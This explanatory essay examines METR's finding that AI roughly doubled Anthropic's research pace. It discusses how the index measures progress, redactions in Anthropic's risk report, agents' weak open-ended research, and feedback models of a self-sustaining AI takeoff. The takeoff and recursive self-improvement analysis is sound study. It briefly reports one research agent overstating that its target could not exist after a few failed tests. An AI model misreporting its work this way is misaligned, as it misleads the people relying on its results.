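METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Benchmarks wear out, because a test that was hard in 2024 may be easy two years later, so no single test can track progress for long. Epoch's index gets around this by placing models and benchmarks on a common scale. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and each model an ability C, and a statistical fit finds the values that best reproduce all the known scores. In simplified form:

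expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here the parameter *a* describes how sharply scores on a benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The index can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' results link the tests.

Each extra point on the ability index multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, as with Elo ratings in chess. A straight line on the index therefore means that those odds are growing exponentially. A steeper straight line means faster exponential growth, but the odds grow faster than exponentially only if the line keeps bending upwards.

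METR found that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The journalists Chan and Huamani quote METR in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* as saying that Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as it had in the previous two.

This confidence interval covers the scatter in the scores but not doubts about how to do the calculation. When METR made other choices in the analysis, its estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, and METR offers two explanations for that lower figure. Anthropic's earlier results may have understated its progress, making the later improvement look too large. That would favour a number closer to 1.4. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than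 other companies do, in which case 1.9 would be the better guide to Anthropic's own pace.

METR's overall judgement is more uncertain than the confidence interval suggests. Most of the project's staff think Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Their judgement covers only well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Developers can also train models most directly on these tasks, because reinforcement learning needs a score. Abilities that are harder to grade, such as choosing a good research question, may have improved more slowly.

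The result also depends on the baseline. METR gives reasons to think that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. If the company's normal rate was 25% higher than METR measured, the speed-up would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5. But METR could also have underestimated the acceleration. Its summary, translated into German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, mentions signs that some growth rates have recently risen further. It adds that AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

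### How much of the increase is due to AI?

METR says a large acceleration would normally be surprising because research has diminishing returns and progress depends on growing compute. Some other input would have to grow remarkably fast to compensate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the increase. Compute growing at its usual rate helps sustain progress but can't explain the acceleration. Anthropic's use of AI in research did grow very quickly over the same period, and METR found the interviews and surveys consistent with AI having doubled the pace.

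METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls that figure substantially uncertain. If the pace of progress doubled, an 80% share would mean that AI added 0.8 times the old rate and everything else added 0.2. With the same share, AI would have added about 0.24 or 1.6 times the old rate at the ends of METR's wider range for the speedup. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and that AI's contribution has grown since.

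This is partly an argument by elimination, and even with training compute ruled out, more staff, more experiment compute or a few unusually good discoveries could also have raised the pace. METR had data on some of these, but the redactions prevent readers from checking how it weighed them. There is also no similar company that went without AI for a year to compare Anthropic with.

Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. Fully autonomous contributions have so far mattered less, though METR saw some signs that they will soon matter more. If METR is right, AI that assists researchers has nearly doubled the pace of progress at a leading company without a closed loop. That is well above the speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times that, as thezvi recalls, Greenblatt had forecast for 2026.

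### Why METR gave staff estimates little weight

Anthropic staff reported the twelvefold gain in informal Slack polls about the company's most capable internal model. The figure was double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. METR discounted the answers partly because respondents put little effort into them.

METR had also found such impressions to be wrong before. In the first half of 2025, it ran a trial with 16 developers who had each contributed to a large open-source project for years. According to IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？*, the developers listed real tasks they needed to do, from bug fixes to new features, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Most developers chose the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They expected AI to make them 24% faster, but tasks with AI took 19%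 longer. Afterwards, they still believed that AI had made them 20% faster.

Those tools are far out of date, so the slowdown shouldn't be applied to Anthropic in late 2026. The gap between the developers' impressions and the measured result is more relevant. If "20% faster" means that tasks took 0.8 times as long with AI, when they actually took 1.19 times as long, the developers overestimated AI's benefit by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting for the same error would reduce Anthropic's twelvefold figure to eightfold. There is no particular reason to expect the same error, but the calculation suggests that faulty impressions like those in the trial explain only a small part of the difference between twelve and two.

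Much of the remaining gap could arise because progress speeds up by less than research work does. Under Greenblatt's formula, if compute grows as before, an eightfold speed-up in research work makes total progress about 2.4 times as fast, and a twelvefold one about three times as fast. The polls are also about the newest model, while the estimated 1.9-fold rate covers a whole year, including months when staff had weaker tools. So the staff estimates may be exaggerated, but they may conflict with METR's result less than they first appear to.

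A new trial could replace guesses like these, and METR began one in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. But METR (2026) reported in February that many more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The people who benefit most from AI are probably among the most likely to refuse, and their absence would make AI look less useful than it is. METR concluded that the results were an unreliable guide to AI's current effect. Random assignment is usually the best way to measure a tool's effect, but it gets harder to arrange as people depend more on the tool.

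### What Anthropic had already reported

Anthropic had published its own estimates in system cards, the documents that describe the tests it runs on each new model. thezvi reports that the card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the acceleration at at least 1.5 about six weeks before METR's assessment, and that the card for Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7. METR got 1.9 because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. These three figures don't show that the speed-up was growing, because the one for Opus 5.5 is a lower bound and the other two cover different sets of models.

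Anthropic was less forthcoming in the public version of its August risk report, which described a large speed-up from AI that was still less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

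A figure of 1.97 is technically below 2, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In a second document released on 5 November, METR judged that the public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL. METR had raised a related objection in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and said the company's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely.

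The models may improve at about the same rate whether the speed-up is slightly below or above 2, but the difference could affect Anthropic's obligations because its Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold, based on her reading of the policy and her colleagues' report.

### Why the public trend looks steadier

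Epoch AI's public index has risen by about 14 to 16 points a year, and it shows no acceleration in 2026 like the one METR found at Anthropic. Even a rise from 14 points a year to 16 would be a speed-up of only 14%. Naam interprets the evidence as showing that the rate of progress rose but has not kept climbing.

Unreleased models could explain some of the difference. Anthropic finished training three of them, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October 2026. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 scored 62.8% on Anthropic's test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers, and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. thezvi suggests Anthropic may have kept Model 2 to itself because it was specialised for internal tasks, too dangerous to release, or likely to help competitors speed up.

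If every model came out three months after it was ready, the public trend would match the internal one three months later, so an acceleration wouldn't stay hidden for long. A growing delay makes public progress look slower than internal progress. Suppose a company's best internal model gains 30 points in a year while the delay grows from one month to four. The public then sees only nine months' worth of progress, or 22.5 points. The delay would have to grow to seven months to reduce the visible gain to 15 points. Model 2 was about three months old when METR finished its work, so such delays probably account for only part of the gap.

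According to thezvi, the public models alone are consistent with a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos and an unchanged rate of progress otherwise. The newer internal models fit that account less well because they continue the faster progress after the jump.

The gap could also arise because METR studied one company. The top score on a public index rises only when a new model beats the best one from any developer. If the leader improves by 15 points a year and a company 13 points behind improves by 28, the second company improves almost twice as fast and catches up in a year, but the top score rises by only 15 points. METR's lower estimate of 1.4 with all developers' models included would fit this explanation, but also the two that METR gives. Similar data from OpenAI or Google DeepMind would show whether their internal progress has sped up too.

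So the public trend doesn't refute METR's finding, but a doubling at one company, in models that few people can use, is weaker evidence about the whole field than a doubling in the best public models would be.

### A one-off speed-up or a rising curve?

Even if the pace at Anthropic has doubled, it could stay at the new level or keep rising. A useful new tool can raise the pace once, after everyone learns to use it, but the pace keeps rising if each better model speeds up research more than the last.

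The table shows three invented companies whose models used to gain one point a month on some index. The first company gains 12 points at once in month five, perhaps by training a much larger model, and otherwise improves at its old pace. The second switches to two points a month and stays there. The third starts at 1.5 points a month, and its pace rises steadily, reaching 2.5 after a year and 3.5 after two.

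| Months since the change | Single jump | Pace doubles once | Pace keeps rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 4.9 |
| 6 | 18 | 12 | 10.5 |
| 9 | 21 | 18 | 16.9 |
| 12 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 18 | 30 | 36 | 40.5 |
| 24 | 36 | 48 | 60 |

All three gain 24 points in the first year, twice their old rate. The jump is fairly easy to recognise if the company has trained models shortly before and after it. The other two are much harder to tell apart, because they never differ by more than 1.5 points in the first year. In the second year, one gains 24 points and the other gains 36.

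One simple test is to draw a straight line from the first score to the last and measure how far the middle score falls below it. If the pace doubled once and then held steady, the middle score should lie on the line. If the pace keeps rising, the middle score falls 1.5 points below the line after one year and 6 points below after two. Suppose an individual model's score typically misses the trend by 2 points in either direction. With one model at each of the three dates, the test has a typical error of about 2.4 points, so the one-year shortfall is too small to distinguish from noise, while the two-year shortfall is clearly visible. Including more models reduces the error, but waiting helps a lot because doubling the period quadruples the shortfall.

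METR's evidence since October 2025 covers about one year. Its figure of 1.9 is an average rate for that year and fits either of the last two columns. There are signs that some growth rates have risen further, and AI's contribution is growing. Both point towards a pace that keeps rising. METR also tentatively found that no major bottleneck is close, which would allow the pace to keep rising, but the public can't assess this finding because Anthropic redacted the analysis.

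The changing mix of causes makes the curve harder to interpret. Suppose the pace was 1.9 times the old rate all year, but AI caused 40% of the increase in the first half and 80% in the second. AI's contribution would have doubled from 0.36 to 0.72 of the old rate, but the chart would show a straight line because the other causes shrank by the same amount. If AI's contribution kept growing after the other causes had faded, the line would start to bend.

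The opposite mistake is to assume that a rising growth rate must come from feedback. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd gives the example of frontier AI companies' combined revenue, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it. If both companies kept their own growth rates, the total's growth rate would rise towards tenfold a year and level off there.

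Something similar could happen within AI research. Suppose AI makes one team twice as productive and the company gradually gives the same tool to every other team. The company's overall pace would rise each month, then level off once everyone had the tool. During the rollout, this rise would be hard to distinguish from a feedback loop. Data on individual teams would help distinguish them, especially data on teams that already relied heavily on AI. If each new model still sped up those teams' work by a similar or larger proportion, better models would be driving the increase. The doubling of self-reported gains since Mythos 5 is slight evidence of this, but Slack polls are too weak to establish it.

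Another year of scores would help most if it covered unreleased models and dated each one by when its training finished. The scores would also need to come from tests that remain hard for the best models. METR's evaluations of public models point to rapid improvement in the abilities that AI research needs, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these abilities are getting harder to measure. Once models get nearly everything right, a benchmark can't distinguish a modest improvement from a large one, so scores could level off even while progress accelerates.

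## Has AI overtaken the collective effort of human researchers?

An early AI research assistant works alongside thousands of researchers, the tools they have built over decades, and an economy that supplies them with chips, power and graduates. A model that did the work of fifty people would add 5% to a company of a thousand researchers, and far less to the field as a whole. So there is good reason to expect that AI hasn't yet overtaken the collective effort of human researchers.

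Bostrom's *Superintelligence* puts this into a formula. He divides the effort that goes into improving a system, which he calls optimisation power, by how hard the system is to improve, which he calls recalcitrance:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

The effort to improve an AI system comes from the project's staff, the rest of the world and the system itself. The crossover is the point after which the system supplies most of this effort. Suppose people supply 100 units of effort and the system supplies 5. Doubling the system's contribution raises the total from 105 to 110, a barely noticeable change. If the system supplies 200 units instead, doubling its contribution raises the total from 300 to 500.

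But a company can run many copies of a model. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can run perhaps millions. People can't outnumber AI for long, so they will stay ahead only if they do something the copies can't.

In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson accepted that machines might one day speed up the whole economy enormously, but doubted that a single project could outpace the rest of the world. He thinks progress comes mostly from many small innovations in many places, which firms buy, copy and adapt. To get far ahead of everyone else, a project would have to improve on nearly everything it now gets from others.

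Paul Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* argues that AI's contribution will grow gradually, because AI will be mediocre at improving AI before it is great at it, and even mediocre help is useful. He expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. That prediction is about the order of events, so change could still be very rapid. Christiano now expects much faster gains, which would come from AI automating AI research the way it has already automated mathematics. If he is right, AI could greatly accelerate research while people are still essential to it.

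### Why the contributions don't add up

"Overtaken" could mean that AI produces more than half of the output, such as code. It could mean that progress would slow by more than half without AI, or that AI alone would achieve more than people alone. It could also mean that one company and its AI are outpacing the rest of the field. AI could pass one of these tests years before it passes another.

Suppose an AI company's models gain 2 points a month on some index. Without AI, the researchers would have to write all the code themselves, and the models would gain only 1 point. Without the researchers, nobody would choose the experiments for the AI agents, and the models would gain nothing. Removing AI would therefore reduce progress by 50%, and removing the researchers would reduce it by 100%. These reductions add up to 150%, so they can't be shares of a single total.

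| How people and AI work together | Progress with both | Without AI | Without people | Sum of the two losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI needs people to direct it | 2 | 1 | 0 | 150% |
| They work on separate problems | 2 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| They mostly duplicate each other's work | 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 40% |

The Shapley value, from game theory, makes contributions add up to the total by averaging what each party adds when it joins first and when it joins last. In the top row, AI adds nothing if it comes first and 1 point if it comes last, so it gets credit for half a point, or 25% of the progress. But this wouldn't help a manager decide whether to cut staff or agents, because cutting the agents would still halve the progress.

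### Who produces more?

AI has overtaken people at Anthropic in the volume of code, since Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. AI also works more hours. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked, or about 86% of the combined hours, though an agent's hour isn't necessarily worth as much as a person's.

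The same study finds that human attention now limits what the agents can do. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Staff have responded by spending more time on "meta-work", such as building tools that show what the agents are doing. Managers increasingly hire for judgement and the ability to work independently, and less for technical knowledge. So people can become more important to the remaining work even as AI produces a growing share of the output.

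A better measure might be the share of tasks on which AI takes the lead. Anthropic's own models rated Claude as leading 26% of tasks at the company in August 2026, and that share had risen by about four percentage points a month since February. At that pace, it would pass half around February 2027. The rise might slow if the remaining tasks are harder to hand over, and humans would still supervise Claude even if it led more than half of the tasks.

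### What would Anthropic lose without AI?

The closest measure to Bostrom's definition is the share of progress that would disappear without AI. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, as METR estimates, removing AI would cut progress by 40%. At the ends of METR's wider range for the pace, the loss would be 18% or 53%, so Anthropic could be on either side of the crossover.

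Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets almost the same threshold. As Cotra summarises the policy, "dramatic acceleration" means that overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that AI is a plausible cause. The two thresholds are close because removing AI would halve the pace if AI had doubled it. Anthropic wrote in a filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" its policy's threshold.

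In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times faster. She works at METR but had no part in its assessment of Anthropic and hasn't seen the unredacted version. Her estimate starts from the doubled pace. Because AI labour doesn't add training compute, she reasons that algorithmic progress must have more than doubled in speed, perhaps to 2.5 to 3 times its earlier rate. She uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and its causes.

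Cotra also assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, so algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Making algorithmic progress 2 to 3 times faster then requires 4 to 9 times as much effective labour.

Cotra raises her estimate to account for the ideas Anthropic has already used up. Research gets harder sooner at the new pace, but hiring hasn't sped up to match, so AI's contribution must keep growing just to maintain that pace. She thinks the labour speed-up is now about tenfold after several months at this rate, though she considers much higher or lower values plausible.

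The result is very sensitive to the estimate of the overall pace. Suppose algorithms used to account for two thirds of progress, as Greenblatt assumes, and AI caused 80% of the increase in pace. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall speed-up then implies a labour speed-up of just under 2 to nearly 12, before any adjustment for used-up ideas. Cotra finds some support in the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff reported, which METR largely discounted.

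If Cotra is right, removing AI would push progress below its old rate, because the same human staff would face harder problems. Algorithmic progress would fall from 2.5 times its old rate to about 0.8 times (2.5/√10). With training compute still growing as before, total progress would fall from 2 times the old rate to about 0.86 times, a loss of 57%. On Cotra's estimate, Anthropic has passed the crossover by this measure, but on METR's central figures, it is somewhat short of it.

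Cotra compares the effect to a time warp in which every researcher gets ten days for each day that passes outside. This is a serial speed-up in Greenblatt's sense, and hiring is a poor substitute for it. If useful research work rises with the square root of the number of researchers, a tenfold gain takes a hundred times as many people. If it rises with the cube root, it takes a thousand times as many. Cotra thinks Anthropic probably couldn't have achieved the speed-up by hiring, "even if you hired every qualified human in the world" (quoted in Linch, 2026, *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*).

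Cotra is comparing two ways to help Anthropic's existing researchers, so the comparison does not mean that AI has overtaken humanity. Computers also do arithmetic for large training runs that no number of people could do by hand, and they have not made the researchers unnecessary.

Experiments could eventually replace some of these estimates. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot that randomly assigned people to use Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each person had eight hours to speed up a script that further trains a model. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone gets an AI model, the design avoids the refusals that spoiled METR's earlier trial. But it measures the advantage of one model over another, so the total benefit of AI could be much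 larger. The task is also to lower a single number, which is the kind of work where AI helps most.

### How far does AI get without people?

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI could not yet design and develop its own successor autonomously. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, McCandlish said METR had more recently found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

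OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. OpenAI used its own measurements to judge that it had met the goal, and Help Net Security reported that same month that over half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed human intervention. The success rate is therefore weak evidence of how the agents would have done alone. OpenAI's next goal, an AI researcher that can advance deep learning, has a target date of March 2028, according to The Indian Express.

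Sarma and colleagues found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors, though a company might have an undisclosed one. They also found no systematic reporting on how much of companies' research is automated, how much compute goes to experiments directed by AI, or how much of the models' improvement comes from AI's ideas. Reporting on the last would be especially useful, because a model can write nearly all of the code for ideas that came entirely from people.

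In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could handle a whole research project. They gave an agent the central question of a good but unpublished paper, then asked that paper's authors to review the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't find the answer online, and the reviewers have already spent months on the question.

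They ran it on two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about how language models' personas are structured and how well developers can control them. The other was about detecting when a model that works with tables receives data unlike its training data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each project, with $3,000 to spend on running models, separate credits for experiments, and internet access.

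The authors rejected both papers, scoring the first 2 out of 6 and the second 1. The engineering was much better than the research. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashed machines and finished their papers with only minor human help, such as a fix for a software bug and a request to write more clearly. In a survey beforehand, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the relevant question had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The agents' first hypotheses were also similar to the authors'.

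The agents did badly when those first ideas failed. In the persona project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. In the other project, the agent considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left before its original deadline. It then argued that the kind of detector it was looking for could not exist, which one of the human authors called a "huge leap" from a few failed tests.

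Better feedback might not have helped much. The agents' own reviewer, a separate copy of the model that saw only the finished paper, pointed out many of the same flaws as the human reviewers. It never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

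Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data-detection project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's software for running agents. This time the agent spent the full $3,000 in just over two days, with almost 100 hours left. It found a better dataset than Claude did, but again ran experiments too small to support a conclusion and contributed nothing new.

Two papers are far too few to estimate how often agents fail at research. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approaches. Some members of the core team are known for thinking that runaway self-improvement is unlikely soon, a bias the paper discloses. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. METR's assessment covers even newer models. But the reviewers' taste can hardly explain the unspent budgets or the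 papers that broke the conference's page limit.

A bigger uncertainty is how much open-ended research AI progress requires. If companies can keep improving their models mainly by raising well-defined scores, AI could do most of the work even if it failed every shadow evaluation. Linch sees METR's finding as evidence for something like this. Linch argues that models still can't run a medium-sized internet business by themselves, so the large speed-up suggests that AI research is more like mathematics, which they are very good at.

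### The apple-picking model

Tom Cunningham, an economist who co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, has a model of how agents could do so much research without replacing people. He compares a research problem to an apple tree. Agents quickly pick the apples within reach, and then their progress nearly stops. People pick more slowly but can keep going higher up. A sensible company pays for agents first, then switches to people once another dollar spent on people brings a larger gain than another dollar spent on agents.

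Suppose the first $1,000 spent on agents improves a training method by 10 points, the next $1,000 by 5 points, the next by 2.5, and so on. Each $1,000 spent on people improves it by 3 points. The company should spend $2,000 on agents and the rest on people.

| Total budget | Best mix | People only | Agents only |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 15 points | 6 points | 15 points |
| $10,000 | 39 points | 30 points | 20 points |
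| $100,000 | 309 points | 300 points | 20 points |

On the small budget, agents easily beat people, and the company has no reason to hire anyone. On the largest, removing the agents would reduce progress by only 3%, while removing the people would reduce it by 94%. A short test could therefore show agents ahead even if the same people would contribute far more than the same agents to a long research programme.

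Some evidence from early 2026 fits this pattern. Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to the training of a small language model over two days. About 20 worked, and together they made training about 11% faster. Karpathy said the improvements were real but not ground-breaking. In a public contest to train a model to GPT-2's level as quickly as possible, two changes credited to AI systems each saved about 1% of the time. Muon, a training method that people invented earlier in the contest, saved 21%, and developers have since used it for far larger models.

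Kirgis and colleagues cite later work in which agents beat a human baseline in the same contest. This is consistent with Cunningham's model, in which each generation of AI models can find improvements that the last one couldn't. He thinks overall progress would still look fairly smooth, because new models arrive often, human discoveries give agents more to improve, and people also use AI in their own work.

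How long people remain worth paying for depends on how quickly better models arrive. In the example, suppose a new model comes out every time the company has spent $2,000, and each new model again gains 10 points from its first $1,000 and 5 from its second. The company would then always do better by paying for agents than for people. People could stop being worth paying for even though each model, on its own, still got stuck.

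### One company against the rest of the field

Even with a very large speed-up, one company could still be behind the combined efforts of the others. Suppose a company has 10% of the world's AI researchers and 10% of the compute for experiments, and only this company has AI assistance. If AI makes its researchers ten times faster, they do slightly more research work than everyone else combined, but they still have only 10% of the compute.

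But its output would rise much less if labour and compute matter equally, as in Cotra's calculation. The company's output would grow by a factor of √10, from 10 units to about 32, while the rest of the world still produced 90. To match the others, its researchers would need to work 81 times faster. If everyone else had equally good AI, the company's share would stay at 10% however much it sped up their research.

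One company would need much better AI assistance than its competitors, or much more compute, to pull ahead in the way Hanson doubts. Anthropic's unreleased models give it some advantage, but McCandlish's defence of the redactions suggests that competitors could use the company's methods if they knew them. That fits Hanson's view that innovations spread. His argument would be weaker if companies kept their best models private for longer, because competitors couldn't buy those models and would find the companies' methods harder to copy.

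## Could the assisted stage become a self-sustaining takeoff?

Anthropic's research has sped up while its staff and stock of chips were also growing. To become self-sustaining, the acceleration would have to continue without that growth. AI would need to take over more of the research, and the work only people can do would have to shrink, though not necessarily disappear.

The share of research work that still needs people could shrink quickly. Tadepalli estimates that each time METR's time horizon doubles, AI becomes able to do about 60% of the remaining work. If 70% of the work needs people today, three doublings would leave less than 5%. That would take about 13 months at the pace METR measured from 2023 onwards, one doubling every 131 days. But the estimate assumes that a task's length decides whether AI can do it. Kirgis and colleagues' shadow evaluations suggest that other limits matter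 too, because the agents settled on weak ideas with plenty of time left.

### How strong is the feedback?

Cunningham and colleagues follow a gain in algorithmic efficiency around the loop. Better algorithms produce a more capable model, the model adds research effort, and that effort produces better algorithms. They multiply the strengths of these links:

feedback strength = m × u × r

Here m is how much a gain in efficiency raises ability, u is how much a gain in ability raises research effort, and r is the returns to research effort. The three multiply because each scales the gain from the one before it, so halving any of them halves the product. If the product is above 1, progress speeds up even with constant staff and chips.

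The economists measure model ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Models trained with twice the compute tend to score about 4.5 points higher, and the economists assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. They set r at 1 because efficiency and research inputs both seem to have roughly tripled each year. The loop then just sustains itself if each extra index point raises research effort by about 15%. At that rate, a 4.5-point gain roughly doubles research effort, which is just enough to double efficiency again.

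There is almost no direct evidence on u, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate from Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. By spring 2026, Anthropic staff reported a fourfold productivity gain. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% a point, so the feedback is a little over half as strong as it needs to be. (The staff were describing Mythos Preview, so the gain and the 16 points belong to different models.)

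The answer changes a lot with other estimates of how much AI helps. The table puts Greenblatt's and Kwa's figures into the same formula.

| Gain in research over 16 points | Gain per point | Feedback strength | Increase needed to reach 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55-fold (Greenblatt's guess) | 3% | 0.18 | 5.6 times |
| 2.5-fold (Kwa's central estimate) | 6% | 0.37 | 2.7 times |
| 4-fold (staff poll) | 9% | 0.56 | 1.8 times |
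| 11.7-fold (break-even) | 15% | 1 | – |

Naam claims the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Greenblatt's guess implies a shortfall in that range, while the staff poll implies one of less than twofold, so part of the disagreement could be about how much AI already helps. All the rows probably understate the shortfall, since they count a gain for researchers as a gain in total research effort, which also depends on compute.

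The break-even figure is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff reported in October 2026. But they were using a more capable internal model, which would spread the gain over more points.

The value of r matters just as much. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year when all stages of training are counted. If research effort still tripled each year, r would be 2.1, the break-even gain would fall to about 7% a point, and the staff poll's 9% would be enough. But research effort may now be growing much faster than that. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If progress didn't speed up to match, r would be lower. The finding that the loop falls short is therefore a first guess that one better measurement could overturn.

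The average since early 2025 also would not show a recent rise in the gain per point. If research effort grew to 1.3 times its starting level over the first 8 of the 16 points, and to 4 times its starting level by the end of the last 8, the recent gain would be about 14% a point, almost enough to break even. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is probably increasing, and point out that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

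A direct measurement would compare similar researchers using models a few points apart. METR's pilot with Claude Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 came close and found a 1.8-fold speed-up. That exceeds 15% per point only if the two models are less than about four points apart.

Feedback can speed up progress a great deal even when its strength is below 1. Suppose a company doubles its research effort by hiring. With r at 1, the new staff eventually double efficiency. If the feedback strength is 0.56, the better models then add another 0.56 of a doubling, which adds another 0.31, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 doublings. At a strength of 0.9, the total would be 10 doublings. So a company just below the threshold could appear to be taking off, but its progress would slow if it stopped hiring and buying chips.

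### More tasks on the same chips

In Cunningham and colleagues' formula, u covers everything a better model does for research, so it combines the share of tasks AI can do with its efficiency on those tasks, which Tadepalli separates.

Take a company with 100 human researchers and enough chips to run AI systems that supply the labour of 300 more. The table shows its total research output, measured in researchers, if tasks are fairly hard to substitute for one another (σ = 0.5).

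| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour of 300 | AI labour of 600 | AI labour of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 300 | 343 | 387 |
| 75% | 400 | 640 | 1,231 |
| 90% | 400 | 700 | 2,703 |
| 99% | 400 | 700 | 3,100 |

With AI labour of 300, raising the automated share of tasks from 50% to 75% increases output by a third, but automating more tasks after that adds nothing. Chips used for a newly automated task are unavailable for the others, so AI labour is spread more thinly. Beyond 75%, people would be more useful if some of them went back to tasks that AI can already do.

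More efficient software solves this problem by supplying more AI labour from the same chips. Tadepalli compares it to population growth. But efficiency has little effect while people still have to do half the tasks. In the top row, ten times the AI labour raises output by only 29%.

In Tadepalli's simulations, efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of cases. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% of simulations with an explosion as a 49% chance of one, because the inputs are noisy and come from the past. One estimate, based on the price of running openly available models, is that software efficiency improves 3.2-fold a year, which would put the returns to research effort at about 1.4. Another is that methods that work at any scale brought only a 2.6-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, which would put the returns at about 0.1.

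### Adding chips and revenue

Both calculations keep the supply of chips fixed. In practice, a better model can earn money to buy more chips, and AI can also help design them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which discoveries in one field make research in other fields more productive and higher output pays for more research. Growth in this economy becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

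Several loops that are each too weak to sustain a takeoff can therefore sustain one together. In one version of their model, Cunningham and colleagues add up the loops' strengths. For example, if the software loop had a strength of 0.6, spending revenue on data and training chips added 0.2, and spending it on research chips added 0.3, the total would be 1.1. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* also concludes that acceleration is more likely when the software and chip loops run together.

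According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, growth is explosive if each dollar the economy spends on running AI eventually brings back more than a dollar of output. An AI company can spend before those returns arrive by raising money from investors who expect them later. Cunningham and colleagues note that investors, not current revenue, fund much of AI companies' spending. The loop could therefore weaken if investors lost confidence, even while the models kept improving.

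In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. This suggests that a little automation elsewhere could matter a lot once software research no longer needs people. The six years start only at that point, so the result doesn't show when the assisted stage would end. Tasks that resist automation don't prevent growth from becoming infinite in this model, provided that AI takes over the others quickly enough.

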